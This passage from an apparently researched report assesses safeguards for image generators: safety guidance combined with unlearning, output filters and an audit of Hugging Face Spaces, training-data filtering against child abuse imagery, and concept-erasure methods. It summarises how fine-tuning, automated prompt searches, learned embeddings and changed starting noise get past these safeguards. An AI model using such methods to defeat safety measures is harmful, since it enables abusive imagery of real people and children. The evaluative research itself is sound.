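| Moderate | 72 | 72 | 68 | 61 | 76 | 79 |
| Weakest | 44 | 48 | 57 | 19 | 58 | 57 |

Guidance added little for nudity, and it made the result worse in two of the eight combinations. In one of these, the result fell from 93 to 84 per cent, a difference of eight prompts. Differences of one or two prompts are not meaningful in a test of this size.

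In the violence tests, SLD tripled the share of safe images at the weakest setting, which seems to contradict the paper's title, but the developer could have had almost the same result without SLD by unlearning a little harder. Shin and colleagues also measured how closely the images resembled those of the original model, on a scale where 1 means no visible difference. Weak unlearning with SLD gave 58 per cent safe images and a resemblance of 0.83, while moderate unlearning without guidance gave 61 per cent and 0.82. SLD compared much worse for nudity, with 48 per cent safe images at a resemblance of 0.78, against 72 per cent at 0.77 from moderate unlearning alone.

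"Ineffective" is still somewhat too strong for violence, because moderate unlearning with SLD was about as safe as strong unlearning alone (76 per cent against 75) and its images stayed much closer to the original model's (0.78 against 0.63).

### Why the two interfere

Shin and colleagues explain that the results are poor because SLD relies on the model's response to the unsafe phrases, and unlearning has trained the model to ignore those phrases. In the numerical example, unlearning might lower the concept prediction from 0.5 to 0.2, the same as the unconditional one, which makes the correction 4 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0. A prompt that produces the same content with different wording may keep its conditional prediction of 0.6, so the result is 3.2, the same as with no safeguard.

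This explanation fits SLD better than SAFREE, which compares embeddings and doesn't use the network's prediction for the unsafe phrases. SAFREE's more likely problem is that the wordings that still work after unlearning have embeddings some distance from those of the listed phrases.

To test their explanation, Shin and colleagues replaced the written phrases with an embedding learned separately for each unlearned model from harmful example images. At the weakest level of unlearning, the share of safe images in the nudity test rose from 48 to 94 per cent with SLD and from 57 to 95 per cent with SAFREE. Resemblance to the original model fell from 0.78 to 0.71 with SLD and from 0.68 to 0.63 with SAFREE. So the unlearned models could still depict nudity, and guidance worked again once it used a representation of the concept that the model responded to.

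It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from repairing the conflict. An embedding learned from pictures may describe nudity better than 17 phrases do. If so, it would help on an ordinary model too, but the published results don't include that comparison. They cover only one base model and one unlearning method. The remedy also requires a collection of harmful images, which researchers couldn't lawfully generate for CSAM. Still, the effects of combined safeguards may not add up, so developers need to test them together.

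### Where filters do their job

Filters are worth using wherever the operator wants them to work. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests to undress someone in a photograph, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). An operator can correct a filter in an afternoon, without retraining anything. The operator can also use blocked requests to identify accounts to suspend.

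Two imperfect filters together can catch more than either alone. If a prompt filter misses a tenth of forbidden requests and an image classifier misses a tenth of forbidden pictures, only one attempt in a hundred gets past both, provided their mistakes are independent. The mistakes won't be entirely independent, because an unusual request may well produce an unusual picture, so the true figure would be higher. Black Forest Labs says that follow-up tests suggested ordinary moderation could nearly eliminate the weaknesses left in its FLUX.2 models, but this is the company's own account of tests it commissioned.

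The developer of an open-weight model has to persuade other people to run the filter. Black Forest Labs tries to do this with licences that require filters, though the licence for its two smallest models doesn't.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes the EU's ban on systems that undress people as covering both tools built for that purpose and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such images. Once the ban applies, a deployer could break the law by leaving out filters, even if it never thought about them.

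### The test on Hugging Face

Bouchaud and Semenzin's report for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, concerns Hugging Face's Spaces. These are demonstrations that let anyone run a model in a web browser, free and without installing anything. A Space's creator writes its code, and Hugging Face hosts it. There were about 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026.

AI Forensics first looked for safeguards. On 25 June it collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Of the nearly 500 Spaces audited, only 3 per cent, or about 15, showed any check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. A language model can misread code, and this one looked only for checks written by the Space's author, so it could have missed filters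 run by outside services. Safeguards would still be rare, though, unless it had missed a great many.

Missing filters would matter little if the models couldn't produce such images, so AI Forensics tested the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. It gave each the same AI-generated picture of a person and asked in plain words for an undressed version. Seven complied without any prompt attack, meaning clever or disguised wording. One request per model is too few to show how often each would comply or how the nine compare. AI Forensics chose the nine models by Hugging Face's default relevance ranking, although news reports describe them as the most popular.

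AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces, which looked ordinary but returned only an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample. Sexual requests made up 73 per cent. Of those, 83 per cent sought to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7 per cent, or roughly 50 requests, concerned a minor. Only 3.6 per cent of requests involved recognisable people. It is unclear how many of the other people pictured were real and how many were AI-made.

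The 73 per cent isn't necessarily a lower bound, though Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they never advertised their Spaces as sexual. People who want a background removed can use Gemini or ChatGPT, but people whom those services have refused must look elsewhere and might try an unfamiliar Space. Someone who gets an error may also reword the request and send it again, so that it is counted twice. The figure is still alarming, but it describes only the traffic to a few Spaces in one week.

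Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. *Modely na Hugging Face svlékají ženy i děti bez jejich souhlasu* (Kurfürst, 2026) reports that the company had not answered questions about moderation from the magazine WIRED, which covered the findings. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to the company on 30 July. Citing WIRED, she wrote that Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools and was working on it, but considered it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. She asked whether the company had ever tried, and what duties the platform, the Space's author and the model's developer each had. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's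 High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online.

Hugging Face's objection may have some merit, because each Space is a program written by somebody else, and prompts needn't pass through it in any standard form. On 5 August, in an update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce intimate images of this kind. That doesn't refute the claim about filtering every prompt, but it suggests that Hugging Face could get round the difficulty by testing Spaces from the outside and then requiring a filter on those that fail, or removing them.

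The first premise therefore holds, though a model may have more than one operator. On Hugging Face, the publisher of a Space and the company that hosts it could each run a filter, but hardly any publishers in the audit did. Many of them probably meant no harm and put up a demonstration without thinking about misuse. That makes the result worse for developers who count on filters, because a safeguard that depends on other people's cooperation can fail through neglect.

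Better moderation of Spaces would stop many people who want a quick result in a browser. It wouldn't affect anyone who runs the same models at home, because the filters run on the hosting service and aren't part of the model weights. Rando and colleagues argued in 2022 that removing sexual images from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter.

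## Filtering the training data

Developers filter training data by deleting images of an unwanted subject before they train a model, on the theory that a model can't depict subjects it wasn't trained on. If this works, the weights never acquire the ability, so there is no separate filter for users to leave out.

Some filtering is now routine. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes an image generator whose developers ran a classifier over the training images to remove potentially inappropriate ones. This was one of several cleaning steps, which also included removing ugly pictures and watermarks. The makers of MONET, an open training set, combined three detectors of explicit content. Two of these give each image a score, and *MONET* (2026) notes that images shade gradually from harmless to explicit as the score rises. There is no obvious cutoff, and the makers set one of the two thresholds by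 hand.

### The discovery in LAION-5B

Filtering became standard advice largely because a Stanford University study found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, an index of some 5.8 billion captioned web images. Stability AI and others had used parts of the index to train Stable Diffusion. The study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), relied mainly on perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from an image's appearance. Child-protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints of known abuse images, so Thiel could look for matches without viewing any pictures. He also used classifiers to find images that weren't yet on the lists, and outside organisations checked those.

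He found more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside experts confirmed roughly 1,000 of them, according to TRT World. That is about one suspected image in every 1.8 million. LAION, the non-profit that published the index, took it offline the day before the report came out. It released a cleaned version in August 2024, but Kamachee and colleagues point out that developers had already trained many models on the original, and that people still use some of them.

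Until then, researchers had assumed that models produced such images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. Thiel's finding added a second possible explanation, though it didn't show how much the illegal images contributed. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that a model needs 200 to 600 training images to imitate a particular face or art style. The thousand illegal images exceed that range, but they don't all show the same face, and a model might be able to produce such images without them by combining the other two kinds.

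The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommended checking future datasets against lists of known abuse material. In April 2024 nine companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to child-safety principles that Thorn (2024), a charity that develops technology against child abuse, had drawn up with All Tech Is Human. Meta (2024) added that it would apply them "as appropriate". In *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promised to remove illegal images from its training data and to keep depictions of children there separate from adult sexual content. The second promise goes much further, and was included because models can combine concepts.

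### How models combine what they learn

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this ability with simple, fully controlled pictures. Each showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, which makes eight possible combinations. A model may be able to learn all three properties from as few as four of these, such as a large red circle and three others that each differ from it in one respect. After enough training, their models could also draw combinations they had never seen.

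The ability to draw unseen combinations tends to appear suddenly. The model must get every property right at once, so its chance of success is roughly the product of its chances on each. If it gets each of three properties right 60 per cent of the time, it gets all three right only 22 per cent of the time (0.6³). At 95 per cent each, it succeeds 86 per cent of the time. A developer who tests a half-trained model may therefore see little sign of an ability that the finished model will have. Okawa and colleagues also found that models take much longer to learn to combine rare concepts, which suggests that reducing the number of examples of a concept may only delay the ability.

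Large models combine some concepts better than others. Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when Okawa and colleagues asked for an oddly coloured panda, it tended to change the background or lighting instead. They suggest that the model had seen pandas in only one colour scheme. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) is consistent with that explanation. It found that the number of different combinations in the training data mattered more for the ability to combine concepts than the number of images. This is a problem for anyone who wants a safe general-purpose model, because developers deliberately train such models on the most varied data they can get.

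### Which concepts would have to go

CSAM combines two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. If a developer deletes only the images that show both, the model still learns each concept from the rest of the data and may combine them. The developer therefore has to delete all images of at least one of the two concepts.

The safest choice is to delete all images of people. Creţu and colleagues cite GLIDE, an early text-to-image model that Nichol and colleagues trained on data without people. Its developers couldn't get it to draw a person, even in a harmless picture. But deleting these images would remove about 42 per cent of CC3M, one of the datasets Creţu and colleagues used. A generator that can't draw people would also be useless for most advertising, illustration and film work, and no commercial or open model on the market has this limit.

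Deleting sexual content sacrifices much less, but people disagree about what counts as sexual, as the makers of MONET found when they had to choose a threshold. Stability AI removed images with high scores for explicit content before it trained Stable Diffusion 2. Researchers still got sexually explicit pictures from the model, although people used it to make them far less than they used versions 1 and XL. Creţu and colleagues chose to delete images of children instead, because "under 18" is a clearer boundary. They included paintings, sculptures and pictures of only part of a body as well as photographs, since a model could learn what children look like from any of these.

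For intimate images of adults, the developer has less choice about what to filter. These images combine nudity with the likeness of a particular person, and the attacker usually adds the likeness later through personalization. Unless the developer removes all images of people from the training data, it can filter only the nudity.

### Finding every picture of a child

To test the defence, Creţu and colleagues first needed a way to find images of children. They compared more than 20 automatic methods, including face-based age estimators, models that answer questions about a picture, and searches for words in captions. They scored the methods on about 10,000 hand-labelled images from CC3M and 2,000 from LAION-Face, a collection of web images containing faces. The table gives the method that found the most children in each category and the percentage it found.

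| What the method examines | CC3M: children found | CC3M: others wrongly flagged | LAION-Face: children found | LAION-Face: others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8 | 5.9 | 67.5 | 7.0 |
| Image only | 87.9 | 10.9 | 86.1 | 7.1 |
| Both | 93.9 | 35.0 | 92.4 | 13.3 |

The combined methods delete an image if either of their two parts flags it, so they miss fewer images of children but include the false alarms of both parts. The best method on CC3M searched captions for any of 556 words and spellings, even inside longer words, so it would flag every caption containing "celebration" because that word contains "brat".

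The 35 per cent is a share of images that show people but no children, because every image in the CC3M test set had people in it. Across all of CC3M, the filter deleted 27.2 per cent of the images. Only about 7 per cent of CC3M images show children, so roughly three in four of the deleted images showed no children.

If 7 per cent of the images in a typical dataset of a billion show children, a filter that finds 93.9 per cent of those 70 million images still leaves about 4.3 million in place. To leave fewer than 600, the upper end of the range for imitating one face or style, a filter would have to find more than 99.999 per cent. Nobody knows whether that range applies to a concept as broad as "child", but no method in the comparison came anywhere near that accuracy.

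The more accurate methods are also slow. The best ones would take between a decade and several centuries to process two billion images one at a time. A developer can shorten that by renting many machines, but the most accurate method would have cost tens of thousands of dollars for LAION-Face, so Creţu and colleagues used a cheaper one that found 87.3 per cent of the children. They estimate that about 519,000 images of children remained in LAION-Face after filtering, and at least 9,800 in the much smaller CC3M.

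### Training models with and without the images

Creţu and colleagues then trained generators from scratch using the Stable Diffusion 1.x architecture. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another on the filtered set. The two models started with the same weights and went through their data in the same order, so any difference between them should come from the filtering.

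The researchers used "child wearing glasses" as a stand-in for CSAM. Glasses, like nudity, change how a person looks and can make it harder to judge their age. The researchers left pictures of glasses in the training data, just as a developer who filtered out only images of children would leave in sexual images of adults.

A total of 1,135 people recruited online judged the results. Each person saw 12 images from a single experiment and rated their confidence, from −3 to 3, that each image showed a child wearing glasses. At least three people rated each image, and any rating above zero counted as a success for the attacker.

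The task was harder after filtering but still easy. With prompts the researchers wrote from a list of terms, an attacker needed 12 attempts on the CC3M model for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and 9 on the LAION-Face model. An automated search for better prompts reduced these to 9 and 7. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of 22 to 24 per cent per image. In the earlier example of a service that suspends an account after 20 suspicious prompts, most attackers would succeed before the suspension.

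Filtering also had a large effect on how old the people in the successful images looked, which the number of attempts doesn't capture. Their average apparent age was about seven and a half with the unfiltered models and about 15 with the filtered ones. Many of the filtered models' successes therefore showed teenagers, who are harder to tell from adults than younger children are but have the same legal protection. The filter would have looked more effective under a stricter definition of success.

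Fine-tuning on a modest number of ordinary, legal photographs of children removed most of the difference. The attacker then needed only one more attempt than on the unfiltered model with CC3M, and no more with LAION-Face. The average apparent age fell to about 11 for CC3M and 10 for LAION-Face. Raters were still slightly less confident than with the unfiltered models, by 0.9 points for CC3M and 0.4 for LAION-Face, compared with more than two points before fine-tuning.

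Filtering made no measurable difference to personalization. The researchers chose three child actors who had become famous too recently to be in the training data, and personalized both filtered and unfiltered models on a few public photographs of each. Five members of the team rated the images, because showing them to strangers without the children's consent seemed wrong. They found the filtered models no worse at producing a recognisable likeness or adding glasses. The test used only ten images per child from each model, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but there is good reason to expect none because the photographs supply what the filter removed.

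### What a perfect filter would do

These filters may have failed because they let some unwanted images through. To test whether a perfect filter would work, Creţu and colleagues needed a concept that was certainly absent from a model's training data. They used Sprigatito, the cartoon character mentioned earlier, a green cat from the Pokémon games. It first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so that model's training data contained no images of it, just as if a perfect filter had removed them.

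The researchers prompted the model with the character's name and 20 written descriptions, five times each, and none of the pictures showed the character. About a hundred attempts are too few to rule out a success rate of 2 or 3 per cent, but perfect filtering clearly worked better against prompts than the imperfect filters had.

Filtering did nothing against fine-tuning, after which 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses. The researchers wondered whether the name had helped, since "gatito" is Spanish for a small cat and the model had already learned the concept of a cat. They scrambled the letters and repeated the experiment. At first the model could draw the character but couldn't reliably add glasses, though it could produce other combinations, such as the character in a forest. After more extensive fine-tuning, 85 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses.

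How far this result applies to CSAM depends on whether a cartoon cat is a fair substitute for a whole category of images. Stable Diffusion was already trained on countless cats and cartoons, so it needed little fine-tuning. A model trained without any images of people would probably need far more. But removing only children leaves all the adults in the data, and removing only nudity leaves swimwear, statues and medical drawings, so in both cases the model still learns closely related concepts.

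Okawa and colleagues' experiments with coloured shapes seem to contradict the Sprigatito result, because fine-tuning was generally not enough to teach their models a new ability. But those models were trained on only 5,000 synthetic pictures, and the researchers warn against applying the findings directly to large generators. The results may differ because Stable Diffusion had already learned most of the component concepts. If so, filtering resists fine-tuning better when it removes more related material, and the removed ability would be hardest to restore in GLIDE, whose training data contained no people.

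### What else the filter removes

Removing related material also damages the model's lawful uses. Creţu and colleagues prompted their models for images of playgrounds, women and mothers, none of which they had meant to remove. On LAION-Face, the filtered model became much worse at generating playgrounds, presumably because every image there contains a face and most faces in playgrounds belong to children. The same filter made no significant difference on CC3M, which has many pictures without people.

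When prompted with "mother", the filtered models generated women who looked older than those from the unfiltered models, by about 12 years on CC3M and 9 years on LAION-Face. A photograph whose caption mentions a young mother usually includes her child, so the filter deletes it, but a picture of a seventy-year-old mother with her grown-up daughter stays. On LAION-Face, the filtered model also generated women and mothers in the style of a painting more often, which suggests that it was less able to make them look realistic.

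The researchers trained further models with filters that raised fewer false alarms, but this didn't solve the problem. Although two of the side effects on LAION-Face disappeared, the CC3M model became worse at drawing playgrounds and more often drew mothers as artworks. A larger dataset should help a model learn what a playground is, but it won't correct the age of mothers, because the filter would still delete images of young mothers more often than images of old ones.

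Standard quality scores, which compare large sets of generated and real images as a whole, mostly missed these changes. The score used here changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering does not measurably reduce quality, but it relied on similar scores and could have missed a similar loss. That study also deleted only 1.2 per cent of its images, against more than a quarter here, so any loss may well have been small.

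In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to keep all the useful information that filtering discards. They point out that a photograph of a rifle on sand also teaches a model about sand, shadows and camera angles. Their model learns from every image but stores what it learns in separate branches. The description "an assault rifle" goes to a branch for unsafe concepts, and "a dark object resting on sand" goes to a shared branch. The developer removes the unsafe branch before anyone uses the model.

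They tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by treating dogs and their relatives as safe and everything else as unsafe. On the newer of two architectures, a model trained only on the safe images drew the requested animal correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the branched model. With its unsafe branch removed, the branched model drew almost none of the forbidden objects. With open weights, though, someone could put the missing knowledge back. The shared branch keeps everything the unsafe images taught except the concept itself, which could make the concept easier to relearn than after ordinary filtering.

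### Small models and newer ones

Creţu and colleagues worked with a 2022 architecture and far fewer images than a commercial developer would use. They expect larger models to be easier to misuse, because a filter of the same accuracy would leave more images of children in the training data. They note that the attacker needed fewer attempts on LAION-Face than on the smaller CC3M.

Another possible explanation for that difference is that the share of images showing children matters more than the number. The researchers estimated that children appeared in about 2 per cent of the filtered LAION-Face and only 0.6 per cent of the filtered CC3M. To test this idea with unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 into a set of 8 million and a set of 1 million, and trained a model on each. The model trained on the larger set produced 20.6 per cent unsafe images, and the other produced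 26.2 per cent. When the team kept the share at 1.2 per cent and changed only the size of the set, the results were nearly the same. If this also holds for images of children, an equally accurate filter would work about as well on billions of images as on millions.

Their experiment is also the best evidence that the results carry over to current designs, because they used a flow-matching transformer, the same general type as FLUX. Automatic classifiers judged whether images were unsafe, using nine categories that ranged from violence to nudity. Nine in ten prompts were meant to provoke unsafe content. When 9.6 per cent of the training images were unsafe, the model produced 26.4 per cent unsafe images. When none were, it produced 16.6 per cent. Deleting every image flagged by any of four classifiers removed nearly 15 per cent of the data but only lowered this to 13.6 per cent. On harmless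 prompts, all the models produced about 1 per cent unsafe images, so ordinary users wouldn't notice whether a developer had filtered the data.

Some of the remaining unsafe output came from the ready-made text encoder. Replacing it with one trained for safety lowered the unsafe share from 16.6 to 9.6 per cent. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the rest to the generator's ability to combine harmless things into harmful pictures, which fits the experiments with coloured shapes. They also took the model trained without unsafe images and fine-tuned it on a small set of entirely safe photographs. Although this was not an attack, the model's unsafe share rose by 8.7 points, to about the level of a model whose training data had been 5 per cent unsafe. Most of their training images came from other generators, however. When they trained on filtered photographs from the web instead, 23.1 per cent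 of the output was unsafe even without any fine-tuning.

The use of glasses as a stand-in for CSAM is a limitation that is harder to fix. The glasses test covers faces, usually with clothed bodies or none, while CSAM involves poses and bodies and may not show a face at all. A small model that easily adds glasses to a face might fail at something much more complex, in which case the experiments overstate the danger.

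### "No protection"

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models". Kamachee and colleagues, who cite this work, agree that enough fine-tuning can always restore the filtered content. They still call filtering a key defence because it forces people to fine-tune a model before they can misuse it.

Creţu and colleagues disagree with Kamachee and colleagues mainly about which attackers matter. In the security game, filtering raises the time needed to adapt the model from zero to less than an hour. That delay is useless against the determined offenders Creţu and colleagues have in mind. Kamachee and colleagues also consider teenagers who want to make fake nude images of a classmate. Many of them wouldn't know how to fine-tune a model, but they don't need to, because they can download a filtered model that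 someone else has fine-tuned. The delay may therefore protect very few people unless the websites that host such models take them down.

The two papers also cover different filters. Creţu and colleagues removed images of children, which an attacker can put back with family photographs. Kamachee and colleagues mostly discuss removing sexual content. An attacker can find plenty of that too, but a model trained without it won't produce intimate images by accident or in response to a prompt alone. Removing both would leave an attacker with more to restore, but Creţu and colleagues didn't test that combination. Part of Kamachee and colleagues' evidence that filtering resists fine-tuning comes from language models, where filtering may work differently.

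It is fair to say that filtering images of children out of the training data gives no protection against someone willing to fine-tune an open-weight model, though it gives some protection against some other people who might misuse it. Filtering also requires the developer to know what to delete before training begins. If a concept turns out to be a problem only later, the developer has to retrain the model or edit the existing one.

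## Concept erasure and the prompts that get past it

Concept erasure edits a trained model, for example to stop it producing nudity, a celebrity's face or a painter's style. It costs far less than filtering the training data and retraining. The change is in the weights, so users can't leave it out as they can a separate safety filter. But most methods change how the model responds to particular words, and users can usually get the same picture in other ways.

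### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues published one of the first erasure methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), in 2023, and researchers still use it as a baseline. ESD reverses the guidance formula for one concept by training the model so that the difference between the conditional and unconditional noise estimates points the opposite way.

The developer needs a description of the concept but no pictures of it, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) explains, because the original model supplies the training targets. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and edits the other by repeating four steps:

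1. The edited copy partly generates an image of the concept, which gives a noisy latent xₜ.
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in xₜ twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt.
3. The program combines the two estimates into a target: unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional).
4. The edited copy estimates the noise in xₜ with the concept's name as the prompt, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the target.

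The number η (eta) sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the concept. In the earlier example, the unconditional prediction was 0.2 and the conditional one was 0.6. With η = 1, the value that *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) used for ESD, the target is 0.2 − 1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = −0.2.

Suppose the training succeeds and the unconditional prediction stays at 0.2. If a user types the concept's name with a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.2 − 0.2) = −2.8, compared with 3.2 in the original model. Raising the guidance scale pushes the picture further from the concept. With η = 0, the target would be 0.2, the same as the unconditional prediction, and the name would have no effect.

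A larger η erases more thoroughly but damages other images. *Obliviate* (2026) measured this on autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece rather than by removing noise. Values between 2 and 3 gave the best balance on one model. On another, raising η further kept improving the erasure but markedly reduced image quality.

The developer also chooses which weights to train. One variant, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture. It suits narrow concepts such as an artist's style. The other, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers and suits concepts such as nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version for flow-matching models.

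ESD's formula includes only the target concept. *CRCE* (2025) points out that it leaves out related concepts, which the developer may also want to erase, and unrelated ones, which the developer wants to keep. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace the erased concept with something irrelevant and to disrupt the layout and content of other pictures.

### Editing the weights in a single calculation

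A second family of methods calculates the new weights directly. In cross-attention, each position in the picture has a list of numbers called a query, and each word has a key and a value. The better a word's key matches a position's query, the more strongly the word's value affects that position. The network computes the key and value by multiplying the word's embedding by two matrices, so editing those matrices can change how a word affects the picture.

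Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), looks for the matrix W that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ |Wcᵢ − vᵢ*|² + Σ |Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ|²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase. Each has an embedding cᵢ and a desired output vᵢ*, usually the output for some harmless concept. The second runs over the concepts to preserve, whose outputs should stay as they were under the old matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step, or "closed form":

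W = (Σ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

*Empty SPACE* (2026) includes a third term that helps to preserve other concepts and guarantees that the inverse exists.

Such an edit can miss wordings that the developer didn't list. Suppose embeddings had two numbers and W had a single row, (3, 3). The concept's name has the embedding (1, 0), and an unusual phrase for the same thing has (0, 1), so both give an output of 3. The developer wants the name to give 1 instead and doesn't think of the phrase. The smallest change that achieves this is W = (1, 3), which leaves the phrase's output at 3. Real embeddings of related wordings overlap, so an edit usually weakens unlisted wordings too, but only to the extent that they overlap with the listed ones. It also weakens any harmless words that overlap with the listed wordings.

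Lu and colleagues' MACE (2024) combines the two approaches. It trains a LoRA for each concept, then merges them all into the model with a closed-form calculation, which lets it erase up to 100 concepts at once. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) says that training a LoRA for each concept takes a lot of compute, whereas UCE needs no training and works on any model with cross-attention matrices of this kind. FLUX mixes words and image patches in shared attention layers, so a developer would have to adapt the edit for it.

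### Suppression and removal

An erasure method can suppress a concept, so that the usual prompts no longer produce it, or remove it, so that the model can't depict it at all. If a developer only suppresses Van Gogh's style, the model stops imitating it when a prompt includes his name, but other inputs could still produce it.

To tell suppression from removal, a tester can avoid the blocked words. If the concept still appears with other wording, or with no text at all, the erasure method only suppressed it. Very quick relearning during fine-tuning is another sign of suppression. Removal is harder to establish, because a tester who fails to recover the concept may have missed a prompt or attack that works.

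Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (*VisualErase*, 2026) used a probe that needs the weights but no text description. It searches for starting noise from which the model produces the concept by itself. With ordinary prompts, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced Van Gogh's style 76 per cent of the time, which ESD reduced to 2 per cent and MACE to 4 per cent. With the probe, the rates were 76 per cent for the original model, 60 per cent for the ESD model and 72 per cent for the MACE model. Both methods had mostly cut the link between the name and the style and left the style itself in the weights.

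A sufficiently powerful search might get a model to reproduce a picture it could not otherwise make, so the probe may overstate how much of a concept the model retains. The comparison lacks the ideal control, a model never trained on a Van Gogh. But Xiang and colleagues' new method scored 0 on the same probe, so the probe doesn't always succeed.

### Why erasure tied to words leaks

The simplest reason prompts can get past concept erasure is that many texts lead to the same image. In the Van Gogh test, an automated prompt search that uses the model's weights raised the success rate against ESD from 2 to 32 per cent. For the singer Taylor Swift's face, the rate rose from 38 to 98 per cent. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) recovered erased concepts from models treated with seven early methods, which suggests that those methods filtered the input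 more than they removed the concepts.

An attacker with the weights can also give the model an embedding that corresponds to no word, because the embedding space is continuous. Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DSS*, had a language model write 256 descriptions of each sensitive concept and mapped their embeddings. Each concept's descriptions clustered around a dense centre, with a sparser edge and similar but harmless prompts beyond it. Erasing only the centre may miss the edge, while erasing the edge too will probably affect some of the harmless prompts. Gong and colleagues use the map to steer images as the model generates them, but this is a separate step that a user of open weights can leave out.

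Harmless concepts can also combine into a harmful picture, so there may be no single concept to erase. Mansi and colleagues give the example of a child drinking beer. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 51 pairs of concepts that are harmless separately but can be unsafe together, such as a syringe and white powder, which suggest drug use. They counted a failure only if the image contained both concepts and a classifier they had trained labelled it unsafe. On the ten pairs with the most prompts, unmodified SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, avoided failure 22.75 per cent of the time. UCE raised this to 38.60 per cent, ESD to 39.87 and the best of the nine defences to 44.62.

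These modest gains overstate how well the defences work, because a model also counts as avoiding the harmful meaning when it fails to draw both concepts. Among images in which both concepts appeared, SDXL without a defence avoided the harmful meaning 6.22 per cent of the time, and no defence raised that above 14.89 per cent. The defences also reduced the share of unrelated concepts that the model drew correctly from 88.52 per cent to between 67 and 78 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to SDXL's architecture, since most of the methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

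The problem grows as models improve. Without any erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided failure on 58.54 per cent of the prompts, while the newer FLUX.1 did so on only 1.57 per cent. The main reason is that FLUX.1 drew both concepts 99 per cent of the time and Stable Diffusion 1.4 did so less than half the time.

Mansi and colleagues designed their own method to erase a combination while keeping its parts. It finds the neurons most responsible for the combination and trains only those. Which neurons are most responsible changes during training, so the method identifies them again at each step, whereas earlier methods chose them once at the start. Mansi and colleagues report attack success rates up to 14 times lower than with other methods. But a developer must still name the combinations in advance, and new ones keep acquiring harmful meanings.

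### The same prompt with different starting noise

Erasure can also fail when the prompt stays the same and only the starting noise changes. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) generated one image from each of 200 prompts in a nudity benchmark, using the benchmark's fixed starting noise, and then 20 more per prompt with random noise. The last column of the table gives the share of these new images in which nudity came back, counting only prompts that had passed the fixed-noise test. The other columns are calculated from the published counts, and all figures are percentages.

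| Method | Failures with fixed noise | Failures with random noise | Return after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 84.5 | 85.2 | 70 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0 | 81.1 | 55 |
| UCE | 35.5 | 33.5 | 25 |
| MACE | 30.5 | 30.9 | 22 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 12.8 | 7 |
| SalUn | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1 |

Koma and colleagues call the fixed-noise test a "safety illusion". That is true for individual prompts, because the test can't show that a particular prompt is safe. But the first two columns are nearly the same, so testing with one noise per prompt gave a fair estimate of how often each method fails overall. The alarming 55 per cent figure also comes from a method that had erased almost nothing. SalUn did best but produced the worst images in the comparison.

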